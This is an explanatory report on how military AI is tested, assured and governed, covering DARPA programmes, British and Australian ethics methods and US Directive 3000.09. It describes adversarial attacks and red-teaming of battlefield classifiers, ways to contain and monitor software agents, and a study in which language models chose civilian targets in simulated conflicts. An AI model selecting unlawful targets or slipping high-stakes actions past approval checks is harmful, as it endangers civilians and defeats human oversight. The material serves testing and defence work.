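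In these flights, the monitor supervised a human rather than an AI. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had tested a related monitor supervising a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

AI has since flown more ordinary aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the operational fleet. The aircraft has a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use several such aircraft for its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which covers combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, where the AI will have to act on incomplete and sometimes misleading information. Valpiani, by then the programme's manager, said "many hard questions remain" about how far to trust combat AI in such conditions.

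### Proving what learned software will do

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tried to prove properties of the complex controller itself, which run-time assurance treats as a closed box. The programme used formal methods, which show mathematically that software has a given property for every permitted input, not just the inputs that testers tried.

One common technique calculates the range of possible outputs from the range of possible inputs. For example, if a controller's output is 2x − y, where x lies between 1 and 1.1 and y between 0 and 0.2, the output must lie between 1.8 and 2.2. If any output up to 3 is safe, the controller is safe for all of those inputs, and nobody has to test each one. A neural network chains together millions of such calculations, and the simplest versions of the technique overestimate the range a little at each stage. For a large network, the calculated range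 can become too wide to prove that the network is safe.

Turek told CSIS that the programme had produced a machine-learning system for avoiding other aircraft and tested it in a real aircraft. Turek gave no failure rate, and by March 2024 was speaking of the programme in the past tense. The test was an advance on simulation, but collision avoidance is well suited to formal methods because engineers can state the goal as a distance. Formal methods are much less useful when nobody can specify the property to prove, such as "recognises a tank".

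Language models are especially hard to make dependable, and DARPA launched AI Quantified in 2024 to work on this problem. The programme's call for proposals stated that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do "do not currently exist". DARPA's *AIQ* explains that developers mostly test models with quizzes designed for people, although a model that answers a question correctly may fail when somebody rewords it. A high score on the original questions would not reveal this weakness. For example, an analyst might ask how long a convoy will take to reach a bridge and get the right answer, then get a wrong one after adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather.

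DARPA's AIQ programme is testing whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee when a model will have a capability and when it won't. NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* describes two groups of researchers, one developing the theory and the other checking it on real models at scale. This division is sensible because a theorem about an idealised model may not apply to the one in service. In December 2025, Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* announced a $3.7 million contract to build the evaluation tools and run the tests. DARPA does not appear to have published results for the programme as a whole, so the question is still open.

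If the guarantee does hold, it will hold only under certain conditions. A theorem might show that a model makes fewer than one error in 1,000 on questions drawn from a certain range, but an enemy who plants false reports can push the questions outside that range.

DARPA is also trying designs that are easier to check from the start. Its CLARA programme combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning for tasks such as planning a course of action, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. Proposals were due in April 2026.

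### Attacking systems to find their weaknesses

Two other DARPA programmes deal with deliberate deception. The older one, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), built defences against altered images and printed patches that make a classifier label a tank as a school bus. A common defence is to add altered images to the training data with the correct labels. The model is then less likely to misclassify images altered in similar ways, but a new kind of alteration may still cause errors.

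GARD produced algorithms, some developed with Google researchers, and tools that anyone can download. By March 2024, DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them for military use. Turek called the defences state of the art but did not say how many attacks they stopped.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly demonstrated these attacks in conditions they controlled completely. DARPA's *SABER* concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

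DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is assembling a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to expose their weaknesses. The aim is to test how dependable autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft are when they could enter service within one to three years. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the test vehicle carries colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone carries colour and thermal cameras. An attacker who fools one sensor may therefore still have to fool another.

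The red team will receive different amounts of information about its targets in different tests. This matters because an enemy who captures a drone can learn far more than one who only sees it overhead, as Ukrainian experts did with the unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia. If attacks succeed only with inside knowledge, encrypting the drone's software may be a better use of money than retraining its classifier.

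The programme was still awarding work in early 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. No results from the programme's tests appear to be public. Keeping a list of working attacks secret is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the defences improved. DARPA could publish how many kinds of attack the red team tried and how many succeeded, without describing any of them.

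Red teams are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a red team may fail to find one because it lacked time or skill, or didn't think of a method that an enemy later uses.

### Containing software agents

AI agents that use software tools are harder to contain than aircraft. A monitor can predict where an F-16 will be in five seconds because engineers have good equations for its motion, but nobody has similar equations for an agent that reads messages, writes code and sends orders. DARPA's 2026 agenda lists fast intervention against a misbehaving agent as an unsolved research problem.

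The agenda proposes starting with distrust of the agent and restricting what it can access. Checking every action in advance could slow the agent too much, so one option is to require approval only for high-stakes actions and review the rest afterwards. A planning agent might be free to search maps but need permission to assign a drone to a target. The weakness of this approach is that a high-stakes action can be mistaken for a low-stakes one. For example, if another program uses a map reference to aim a weapon, changing that reference is as consequential as giving the order to fire, even though the change looks harmless.

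### The British approach

British research has paid more attention to the people who use autonomous systems. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) describes the £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Programme, which was publicly funded and coordinated by three universities. The programme aimed for systems that are both trustworthy and trusted by individuals, society and government.

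A force can achieve one of these goals without the other. Krause describes a trade-off between a system's capability and how much freedom it has. If a drone can land safely in strong winds but crews insist on landing it by hand, they waste its ability. If it plans its own routes but often fails to detect power lines, crews who let it fly unsupervised trust it too much. Krause found that trust among the armed forces was underdeveloped and that there was little research on it.

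DARPA has also studied trust, in an air combat programme that fitted training jets with sensors to record pilots' physical responses while an AI did the fighting and the pilot managed the wider battle. Turek said earlier DARPA research had found that people tended to trust an AI too much if their first experiences with it went well, and too little if they went badly. A relaxed pilot is a good sign only if the AI is reliable in that situation, so researchers need to compare the trust measurements with the AI's error rates.

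Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, does research and advises the government, so a scientist who finds a fault may still work there when officials write the contract. DARPA's programme managers serve limited terms. One of them, Valpiani, was due to leave within weeks of the July 2026 F-16 announcement, and DARPA relied on a deputy from the Air Force Research Laboratory for continuity.

Dstl's potential advantage is smaller when other organisations hold the knowledge. Krause expected the UK to develop many new autonomous systems with companies that had never worked with the Ministry of Defence. Unless the contract gives the ministry access to a company's test records, the ministry's scientists may know little about the product beyond what the company's sales staff choose to tell them.

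### From research to procurement

Researchers have to hand a result over to others before troops can use it, and much of the evidence behind it applies only to the original experiment. For example, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the safety of a planned test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. A human flies into and out of the test range, the team plans every scenario beforehand, and a safety pilot can take over at any time. The paper describes its analysis as a subset of what an operational system would require.

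The last step of the X-62A's fallback was to hand control to a safety pilot in the cockpit, and this is the hardest step to replace. The US Air Force wants to use lessons from these flights in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which have no cockpit. Their fallback must steady the aircraft and then bring it home or end the flight safely, perhaps without a radio link. The X-62A's excellent safety record provides little evidence that a fallback can do this without a pilot on board.

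An agent's win rate loses most of its value as soon as engineers retrain the agent, but evidence about parts that stay the same remains useful for longer. A verified monitor can still be useful on a new aircraft that has the same handling, sensors and limits. Engineers can also reuse test methods, as well as simulators they have checked against real flights. A list of known failures may be the most useful, because the next team can test for each of them on the first day.

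The buyer needs an exact record of what has changed to know which evidence still applies. DARPA's 2026 agenda calls for records that follow an AI system from training to deployment, including parts that other AI systems wrote. It also suggests running old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing their behaviour. If the two versions differ only on images of snow, testers can concentrate on those images.

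Research budgets usually don't cover the new trials. DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024) describes a three-phase funding scheme for small companies. The first phase provides up to $275,000 for about six months, and the second provides $1.8 million for two to three years. In the third, the company turns its prototype into a product, with no time limit and no money from the scheme.

If each trial of the tank-hunting drone cost $20,000, the 299 trials without a failure needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 would cost about $6 million. A company that spent its entire second-phase award on trials could afford only 90 and would have no money left to build the drone.

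Funding can come from the armed service that wants the system or from private investors. Turek told CSIS that the commercial route is sometimes the most efficient, because a company with other customers can maintain a product without depending on defence budgets. DARPA helps research teams find investors and places experienced entrepreneurs with them for a year or more. But a survey DARPA cites found that investors care most about a company's team, business model, product, market and industry. Investors will pay for tests that help sell the product. Civilian customers have no reason to ask how it performs under jamming, so the military buyer will probably have to pay for those tests.

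A military service short of money can be tempted to accept a research demonstration as proof that a system is dependable. The Pentagon's operational test office exists partly to prevent this, but many fast-track programmes fall outside its oversight.

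## Can ethical principles be turned into requirements that engineers can test?

Trials can measure how often a drone hits the kind of object its makers intended. Governments also promise that their military AI will be ethical, but the principles behind that promise are much vaguer than a hit rate. Engineers can turn some of them into testable requirements, but only after somebody has made moral choices that no trial can settle.

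### Reliability as an ethical principle

Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* lists the five ethical principles for AI that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. NATO adopted six in 2021. The UK published its own in June 2022 alongside its defence AI strategy, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*.

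| Concern | United States | United Kingdom | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the system | Responsible | Responsibility | Responsibility and accountability |
| Bias and unintended harm | Equitable | Bias and harm mitigation | Bias mitigation |
| Whether people can understand it | Traceable | Understanding | Explainability and traceability |
| Whether it works as it should | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
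| Whether people can stop it | Governable | Part of responsibility | Governability |
| Other | None | Human-centricity | Lawfulness |

Reliability appears in all three lists. The US and NATO versions are nearly identical. Under both, each AI system should have "explicit, well-defined" uses, and the military should test the system's safety and security within those uses throughout its life. The UK asks for systems that are "suitably" reliable. *Reliability*, part of a British set of training cards for developers and officials, includes the question of how to decide what "suitably" means.

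Reliability belongs among ethical principles because an unreliable weapon harms people whom nobody chose to attack. But a weapon that works as designed can also cause wrongful harm. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was one of a group searching for fuel canisters near a petrol station. Moffett (2026) argues in *Faster, not wiser* that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. The fault was in that targeting rule, and making the drone more reliable would only have made it follow the rule more often.

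### From a sentence in a policy to an acceptance limit

Under the UK's harm mitigation principle, those responsible for an AI system must reduce the risk of unintended harm. Officials might decide that this means the tank-hunting drone must hold fire when civilians are close to the tank. Engineers would have to make that rule more specific in several steps before anyone could test it, and each step involves a value judgment.

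| Step | Choice for the drone | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Reduce unintended harm to civilians | Harm that a commander foresees and accepts is a separate matter |
| Event to prevent | An attack with a civilian within 30 metres of the tank | People farther away, and damage to homes or water supplies, do not count |
| Measure | The share of scenes with a civilian inside the circle in which the drone attacks anyway | A family of five counts the same as one person |
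| Test | Separate sets of scenes for adults standing, adults lying down and children | These groups need their own results and others do not |
| Acceptance limit | No more than 2 percent in each group, with 95 percent confidence | The drone's military value justifies that much risk |

The 2 percent limit requires 149 scenes without a failure in each group, or 447 in all, but engineers cannot calculate whether 2 percent is the right limit.

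The choice of groups can decide whether the drone passes. Suppose it wrongly attacks in 20 percent of scenes with children and 0.5 percent of scenes with adults. If children appear in one scene in 20, its average is about 1.5 percent, which is within the limit, but it would fail badly if children had a separate limit.

The harm that the 2 percent limit allows depends on where the drone flies. Officials who accept the limit without asking about the setting have not really decided how much harm they will tolerate. If 5 percent of the tanks the drone finds in farmland have civilians nearby, 1,000 attack opportunities will lead to about one attack with a civilian inside the circle. In a town where 40 percent of the tanks have civilians nearby, the same number of opportunities will lead to about eight such attacks.

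A drone that never attacked would also meet the first requirement, so the buyer needs a second, perhaps that the drone attacks at least 90 percent of tanks with nobody nearby. Engineers can usually improve one result at the expense of the other by making the software more or less cautious. More caution protects civilians but leaves more enemy tanks to fire on friendly troops, so a commander or minister should choose the balance and publicly accept responsibility for it.

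The law fixes some limits. It forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so the only acceptable rate of choosing them as targets is zero. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested how language models select targets in simulated conflicts. Every model it tested chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. The models are more than a year old, so those rates are a poor guide to how current models behave, but the measure is still useful. No test can prove that a model's rate is zero, so it is safer to keep such a model from selecting targets at all, or to block protected sites in separate software.

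Other principles place requirements on people. In September 2025, David Whetham, a professor of military ethics at King's College London, told the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, a group of British parliamentarians, that a study that year had found that students on the UK's Advanced Command and Staff Course valued AI but lacked basic knowledge of it (*AI in Military and Defence*, 2025). If personnel lack that knowledge, the ministry could fail to meet its principle of understanding even with the most explainable software available.

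### Australia's questions and tools

In July and August 2019, 104 people from 45 organisations met in Canberra to work out how defence projects could handle these choices. They posted short claims about military AI on an online platform, then rated one another's claims and the evidence for them. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, report that participants found existing principles inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. Instead of adding another list of principles, Devitt and colleagues grouped the claims into 20 topics under five "facets", each with a question:

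- Responsibility: who is responsible for the AI?
- Governance: how do people control it?
- Trust: how can people trust it?
- Law: how can people use it lawfully?
- Traceability: how do people record its actions?

The first of the method's three tools is a six-step checklist. Developers describe the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, and how it will work with its operators and resist misuse. They then explain which frameworks they will follow, bring in subject experts and choose suitable ways to verify the system.

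The second tool, a risk matrix, tracks problems the team finds. In the drone's matrix, one row might record that the software misses people lying down and that the data lead must add images of them before field trials. The third is a formal legal and ethical plan that contractors write for larger projects whose ethical risk is above a set threshold.

The method came from a single workshop and is not official Australian policy. It makes a team ask who is responsible and what could go wrong, but somebody still has to choose a figure such as the drone's 2 percent.

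*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) was its first formal application. The paper considered a command system, not yet built, that would help one operator manage many uncrewed vehicles. In 2018 an experimental version had let one person manage 17 vehicles, a job that would usually take about 68 people. It already had one legal safeguard, a display that took the operator through nine required steps before they released a weapon. Such a display can prevent the operator from skipping a step, but it can't ensure that they think about each one.

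Gaetjens and colleagues found that Australia's defence department needed policies on training, data and accountability for decisions made with AI. They also found that the method needed clearer definitions. The work took the equivalent of one full-time post for about three months and used only parts of the checklist, without the risk matrix or the formal plan. They wrote that many of the topics needed further study.

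### What changed in Athena AI

Athena AI, a targeting aid from an Australian company of the same name, searches images for people and objects that troops may not attack. It alerts the operator to civilians, injured people, signs of surrender and protected symbols such as the red cross. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how Athena AI developed alongside the Australian method.

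The team began with hard cases written by a former military legal officer. Lawyers, philosophers and human-factors specialists then discussed how the law of war and a force's rules of engagement might be written in code. Their workshops produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. Engineers also asked what would happen if the system mislabelled something, and entered the risks in a matrix that they check at every project milestone.

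Because of this work, the team added to the AI's training and separated the training data from the data used to check it. Engineers can now trace each neural network to its data, training settings and test results. Operators can see the AI's confidence and the probability of blast damage, and a person remains responsible for the decision to attack.

Roberson and colleagues acknowledge that responsible design takes time and money, and that companies work to shorter deadlines than universities. Their team had to invent ways to identify and track ethical problems, and to accept that "perfectionism is the enemy of progress". Legal reviews of weapons usually come late, when changing a design is harder. Roberson and colleagues conclude that ethical design will need mandates, for instance in the rules for buying and testing equipment.

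Their account is better evidence that a small company can follow the method than that the method works. One of them works for Athena AI, and several work for the government-funded centre that helped design its ethical framework. They don't report error rates or compare the system with a version built without the method. Independent tests were still under way.

The system's design also creates a risk for the ambulances it misses. If it recognises 95 percent of ambulances, an operator may come to treat the absence of an alert as permission to fire, and the other 5 percent would then be in more danger than before. A fair test would therefore measure what operators do both when Athena AI gives an alert and when it does not.

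The closest independent evidence is the officer-cadet experiment by Dobos and colleagues, in which labels imitating Athena AI's made no significant difference. The published estimates, converted to probabilities, suggest that in one set of clips cadets decided correctly over 90 percent of the time when the approaching person carried a rifle, but only about 30 percent of the time when the person carried a camera. The labels therefore had much room to reduce shootings of people carrying cameras, which is the kind of mistake such an aid should prevent.

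### ASIMOV: measuring how hard a situation is

Behaving well in a crowded market is a harder test for an autonomous system than behaving well in an empty desert. DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) aims to measure both the ethical difficulty of a situation and a system's readiness to handle it. Keller compares this with technology readiness levels, the scale engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature an invention is.

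The programme, which does not build weapons, is developing software that can quickly generate many variations of a scenario, with increasing ethical difficulty, according to DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values*. The first version might be a lone tank. Later versions could add an ambulance behind it, then poor visibility, then friendly troops under fire who need the tank destroyed at once. Testers could see when the system starts to make bad choices. DARPA also wants to give testers a common language for describing the results, and the programme has a group of ethical and legal advisers.

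Rating the difficulty of each test case would make scores more informative, because a good average can hide failures in the hard cases. But those cases are often hard because competent people disagree about them. If eight of ten experienced officers would hold fire and two would attack, testers could count attacking as an error, count both choices as acceptable, or mark the case as one that no machine should decide. The third option may be the most useful, because it would turn the difficulty score into a limit on where a commander may send the weapon.

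The designers must also decide how a machine should represent doubt. Peggy Wu, a scientist at the defence company RTX, told The New Republic that doubt for a machine is more like probability, and that considering alternative actions quickly requires enormous amounts of computation.

In December 2024, DARPA announced seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). The programme was to last 24 months, but DARPA does not appear to have published results, and civilian research offers no ready substitute for them. Dennis, Quan and Slavkovik surveyed existing tests of machines' ethical competence and found them fragmented, with no agreed standards for comparing systems.

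### In the Moment: matching a trusted person

DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in March 2022, tries to build algorithms for decisions that have no single right answer. DARPA (2022) observed that two experienced commanders facing the same situation may reasonably choose differently. Its researchers therefore measure the priorities of people whom others trust and build algorithms that apply the same priorities. They started with battlefield triage, deciding which casualties to treat first. According to DARPA (2023), Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the algorithms, and a separate company, CACI, evaluates them.

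*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) shows how this can work. Each test scenario has some background, a question and several possible answers, which the researchers labelled as showing a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. For example, a medic might run to a casualty under fire or wait for the shooting to stop. A model scores a point for waiting if it has to match a cautious medic, or for running if it has to match a bold one.

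British and American researchers tried the approach with UK military medics in October 2025, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. They first measured four priorities in each participant:

- the casualty's merit, such as whether to treat an attacker or the victim first
- the casualty's likely quality of life
- how long the casualty could expect to live
- affiliation, such as whether to favour someone from a similar military background

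The participants then saw decisions by a simulated lead medic in virtual-reality disasters. An AI made those decisions, using priorities that either matched the participant's or did not. Participants said whether they would delegate to this medic, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. This kept their opinions of AI out of the results, but the trial therefore did not test whether they would delegate to a medic they knew was an AI.

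Dstl announced the trials in March 2026 without giving results. Earlier American results are favourable, but they come from the programme's contractors. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that its aligned algorithms outperformed ordinary models and earned higher trust ratings. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay reports for CACI that alignment predicted trust and that alignment on several attributes predicted delegation. The American programme's second phase began in April 2025 and covers decisions that people would delegate entirely to AI. It also extends the work to cybersecurity, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026).

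A trusted algorithm is not necessarily ethical. A medic might trust an AI because it shares the medic's bias towards friendly soldiers, but favouring one's own side is unlawful because the Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat the wounded. The programme's methods could still be valuable if developers first ruled out unlawful choices and matched a medic's priorities only among the rest. Even then, a unit with ten medics could have ten algorithms, each matched to a different medic, that rank the same casualties differently, and somebody would have to choose whose priorities to use.

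### When principles conflict

The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo has analysed these trade-offs with Alexander Blanchard and Christopher Thomas. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?*, Taddeo argues that the main question is where to set the thresholds. AI will always be somewhat unpredictable, so a society has to decide how much control it will give up in return for the benefits. Taddeo thinks this decision needs a public debate, which has barely begun.

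The best-known conflict is between explainability and performance, since the most accurate model may be the hardest to understand. Gaetjens and colleagues suggest that a less efficient algorithm is sometimes better if it reasons more like a person. Suppose an opaque model is wrong in 4 percent of its recommendations, and reviewers who cannot see its reasons catch a quarter of the mistakes. Then 3 percent of the final decisions are wrong. A simpler model is wrong in 6 percent of its recommendations, but reviewers can follow its reasoning and catch 60 percent of the mistakes, so only 2.4 percent of the final decisions are wrong. The simpler model is better for a planned strike, which reviewers have time to check, but the opaque model would be better for a ship's defences, which may have to fire before anyone can review the decision.

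Traceability can conflict with security. A detailed log of what a drone saw and why it attacked helps investigators, but it also helps the enemy if they recover the drone intact. Encrypting the log reduces this problem, and so does sending it home before the attack, if jamming doesn't block the transmission.

The most serious conflict is between protecting one's own troops and sparing civilians. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) studies a simulated autonomous weapon that scores its options on both. A simple version of such a calculation is

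score = w × force protection + (1 − w) × proportionality

Suppose a weapon's software gives force protection a weight of w and proportionality a weight of 1 − w. If firing scores 0.9 for force protection and 0.4 for proportionality, while holding fire scores 0.2 and 0.9, the weapon fires when w is above about 0.42 and holds fire when it is lower, so a small change in w near that threshold can determine whether people die.

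The paper proposes letting an autonomous system run many scenarios and work out the weights automatically. This would save time, but the weights would depend on which scenarios the system happened to run, and no person would have judged that they were right. The formula also has a legal problem, because proportionality is a limit on attacks, and a large benefit to friendly troops cannot make an attack lawful if it is expected to do excessive harm. Engineers could have the system rule out disproportionate attacks first and weigh only the remaining options.

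### Could machines fight more ethically than soldiers?

Soldiers kill unlawfully out of fear, anger and revenge, and make mistakes when they are exhausted. Whetham and Payne (2019), in *AI in defence of uncertainty*, accept that machines are free of these emotions and of fatigue, and so might choose better. A drone can also wait to identify an armed stranger when a frightened soldier would shoot first, because nobody dies if the stranger destroys the drone.

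David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has come round to this view. A commission he chaired in 2014 concluded that nobody could program such weapons to obey the Geneva Conventions in ground operations. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from a talk in June 2026, he argues that advances in AI mean this is no longer true. Commanders already weigh military effect against civilian harm, and software could make those weights explicit and record them. Investigators could then examine the reasoning, which is seldom possible for a decision a soldier made in three seconds under fire.

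The most striking evidence for the argument comes from BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, which attended Whetham's September 2025 session. BCS reported that Whetham's research had found that lethal autonomous weapons adhered more strongly to British Army values than British soldiers did, without any loss of military effectiveness. The parliamentary group's published record does not include this finding, but quotes Whetham as "cautiously optimistic" about chances to act more ethically, with a project on evacuating casualties by drone as the example. The record omits some of the discussion, so Whetham may well have made the claim aloud. But no published study behind it appears to exist, and the claim should carry little weight until there is one, because nobody can check which weapons, soldiers or tests it refers to.

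A study of this kind would be difficult to design. *Ethics Foundations*, another of the British training cards, lists the Army's values as courage, discipline, respect for others, integrity, loyalty and selfless commitment. A drone has no fear to overcome and no life to risk, so calling it courageous or selfless means little. Discipline is easier to test, because software can follow rules consistently.

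The available human baseline also comes from written dilemmas. The Jubilee Centre's *Soldiers of Character* (2023) found that junior British officers were well aligned with the Army's values but did less well on dilemmas that set compassion against the mission. Comparing their answers with a machine's would show which does better on written dilemmas. The results might differ in combat, where the officers' judgment might suffer from fear and fatigue, and the machine's from jamming, decoys and unfamiliar scenes.

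Consistent obedience is good only when the orders are lawful. A soldier can refuse to fire on a petrol station where people are sheltering, but a drone trained to find fuel canisters will attack it. Designers could build in refusals, but a government that wanted to commit crimes would leave them out. A fair comparison of soldiers and machines should therefore include unlawful orders. Whetham and Payne add that uncertainty has prevented many wrongs, so using machines that never hesitate might remove one of the safeguards that soldiers provide.

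### Dignity and responsibility

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if the machines made fewer mistakes. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) traces people's horror at these weapons to three sources: machines with their own ideas of whom to harm, the absence of a human from the decision, and machines that lack the information to be accurate. Better engineering can address inaccuracy, and tests can reveal some unexpected choices, but a weapon that passes its tests may still make the decision without a human.

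In *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*, Hale (2026) reports that António Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and insists that only humans should make life-and-death decisions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measures this kind of moral opposition separately from worries about performance. One of its questions is whether machines should never make such decisions without human control. People who firmly agree have no reason to change their minds when a drone's error rate falls.

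The dignity argument behind this view is that killing is so grave that some person should recognise the victim as a human being and be able to hold back. Critics reply that an artillery crew firing at a map reference does not recognise anyone either. They add that if a machine would kill fewer civilians, refusing to use it sacrifices real people for a principle. Both replies have force, but the artillery crew at least chooses the place and time, and can stop if it learns that a family is there. Dignity is therefore a strong objection to a weapon that spends hours searching a wide area for people, but it has almost no force against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

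The responsibility objection is that nobody may be to blame for a machine's decision. Whetham rejects this by comparing machines to military dogs, which also act on their own initiative. Nobody court-martials the dog, and few people would put all the blame on its breeder, so the handler and the commander remain accountable. Omand likewise holds that the commander who set the machine's weights is responsible.

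These answers identify someone to hold accountable, but that person may not have had enough control to deserve the blame. A handler knows the dog, sees what it sees and can usually call it back. A commander may receive 1,000 identical drones with software that changed last week, and lose contact with them before they attack. If the commander could not have foreseen the failure, punishment would be unfair and would do little to prevent another failure. The comparison with a dog handler is more accurate if the commander has seen the test results, knows where the weapon fails and may refuse to use it.

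In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026, Elke Schwarz argues that starting with how to make weapons legally compliant distracts from whether present choices are leading to a more violent future. The tank-hunting drone could pass all 447 of its scenes and still lead a government to order far more attacks. A requirement for the drone cannot limit the number of attacks, so the limit would have to apply to the people who order them.

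## What do national rules require before an autonomous weapon is fielded?

An ethical requirement protects people only if someone can reject a weapon that fails it. In the United States, a small group of senior Pentagon officials has that power over most autonomous weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 describes their task. Many people wrongly believe that the directive bans such weapons or always requires a human in the loop.

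### Which category a loitering munition falls in

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose a company offers the US Army one that hunts tanks. Its category depends on whether a human operator or the munition itself selects the tank.

| How the munition attacks | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
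| The crew picks one tank on a screen and the munition homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The crew marks a search area and the munition attacks any tank it finds there within 30 minutes | Autonomous | Yes |
| The munition searches in the same way, but the crew watches live video and can abort | Operator-supervised, and therefore autonomous | Yes |
| The crew can switch between picking the tank and letting the munition search | Both | Yes |

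When the munition searches, the crew has approved a type of target, not a particular tank or formation. The company could avoid the senior review by removing the search mode. Advising crews to leave it off would probably not be enough, because the weapon would still have a mode intended for autonomous attack.

### Which weapons are exempt

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

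- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, or bases with people in them, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for manual control
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer that disables a drone's radio

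The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that fire at "materiel", meaning equipment and other objects. A supervised gun that shoots down drones over a base is exempt, but the same gun would need senior review if it selected and fired at people climbing the fence. The supervised loitering munition isn't exempt either, because it searches for tanks instead of defending against an attack.

Weapons exempt from senior review still need testing and a legal review. The Pentagon's procurement guidance must also require officials to record why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. Without that record, a service could skip the senior review by privately deciding that a weapon was exempt.

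Rules other than the senior review also cause delay. In November 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued guidance to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many counter-drone weapons that defend bases would be exempt from the senior review if an operator supervised them, so other rules must account for much of the wait.

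The directive does not cover some systems, including cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones, and munitions that an operator steers by hand with a laser or wire.

### What the tests have to cover

An autonomous weapon must first go through verification, which checks that it meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does the job troops need. Testers then try it in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. For a weapon that hunts tanks, this would mean trials with decoys, smoke and jamming, run by people trying to make it fail.

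The directive also requires the munition to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. For example, wind might carry it outside its search area while it is following a tank. With a working radio link, the crew could tell it whether to continue, but under jamming it would have to break off. Testers need to try both cases, because a munition that works with a link may have a fault in the software that takes over without one.

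Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system with new data, so that the army can respond when the enemy builds a better decoy. The directive requires further testing after such changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features.

How much testing an update needs depends partly on whether it changes how the system moves between operating states. A munition might have four states: searching, tracking, diving and breaking off. A "state transition matrix" describes which state can follow which. If an update improves the tracking software but doesn't change the matrix, tests of tracking and a check of the safety features might be enough. If an update lets the munition go straight from searching to diving, it changes the matrix, and the Pentagon's operational test office may order new trials of the whole weapon.

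The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it does not specify those thresholds. The munition's sponsor and testers would have to agree on a figure, such as no more than one wrong attack in 100, and defend it to the reviewers.

### Two senior reviews

Three senior officials must approve the munition before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

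| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, training and doctrine allow it |
| Risk of failure | The design reduces the risk and takes account of people and objects that are not targets | The safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in the environment, data and use |
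| Testing | A plan exists for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct faults quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

The first review mostly covers plans, but it comes when changes are still cheap. If the reviewers don't think an abort button is enough, engineers can design the munition to break off its attack when its link fails. By the second review, the army may have trained crews and paid for a factory, so refusing approval would cost much more.

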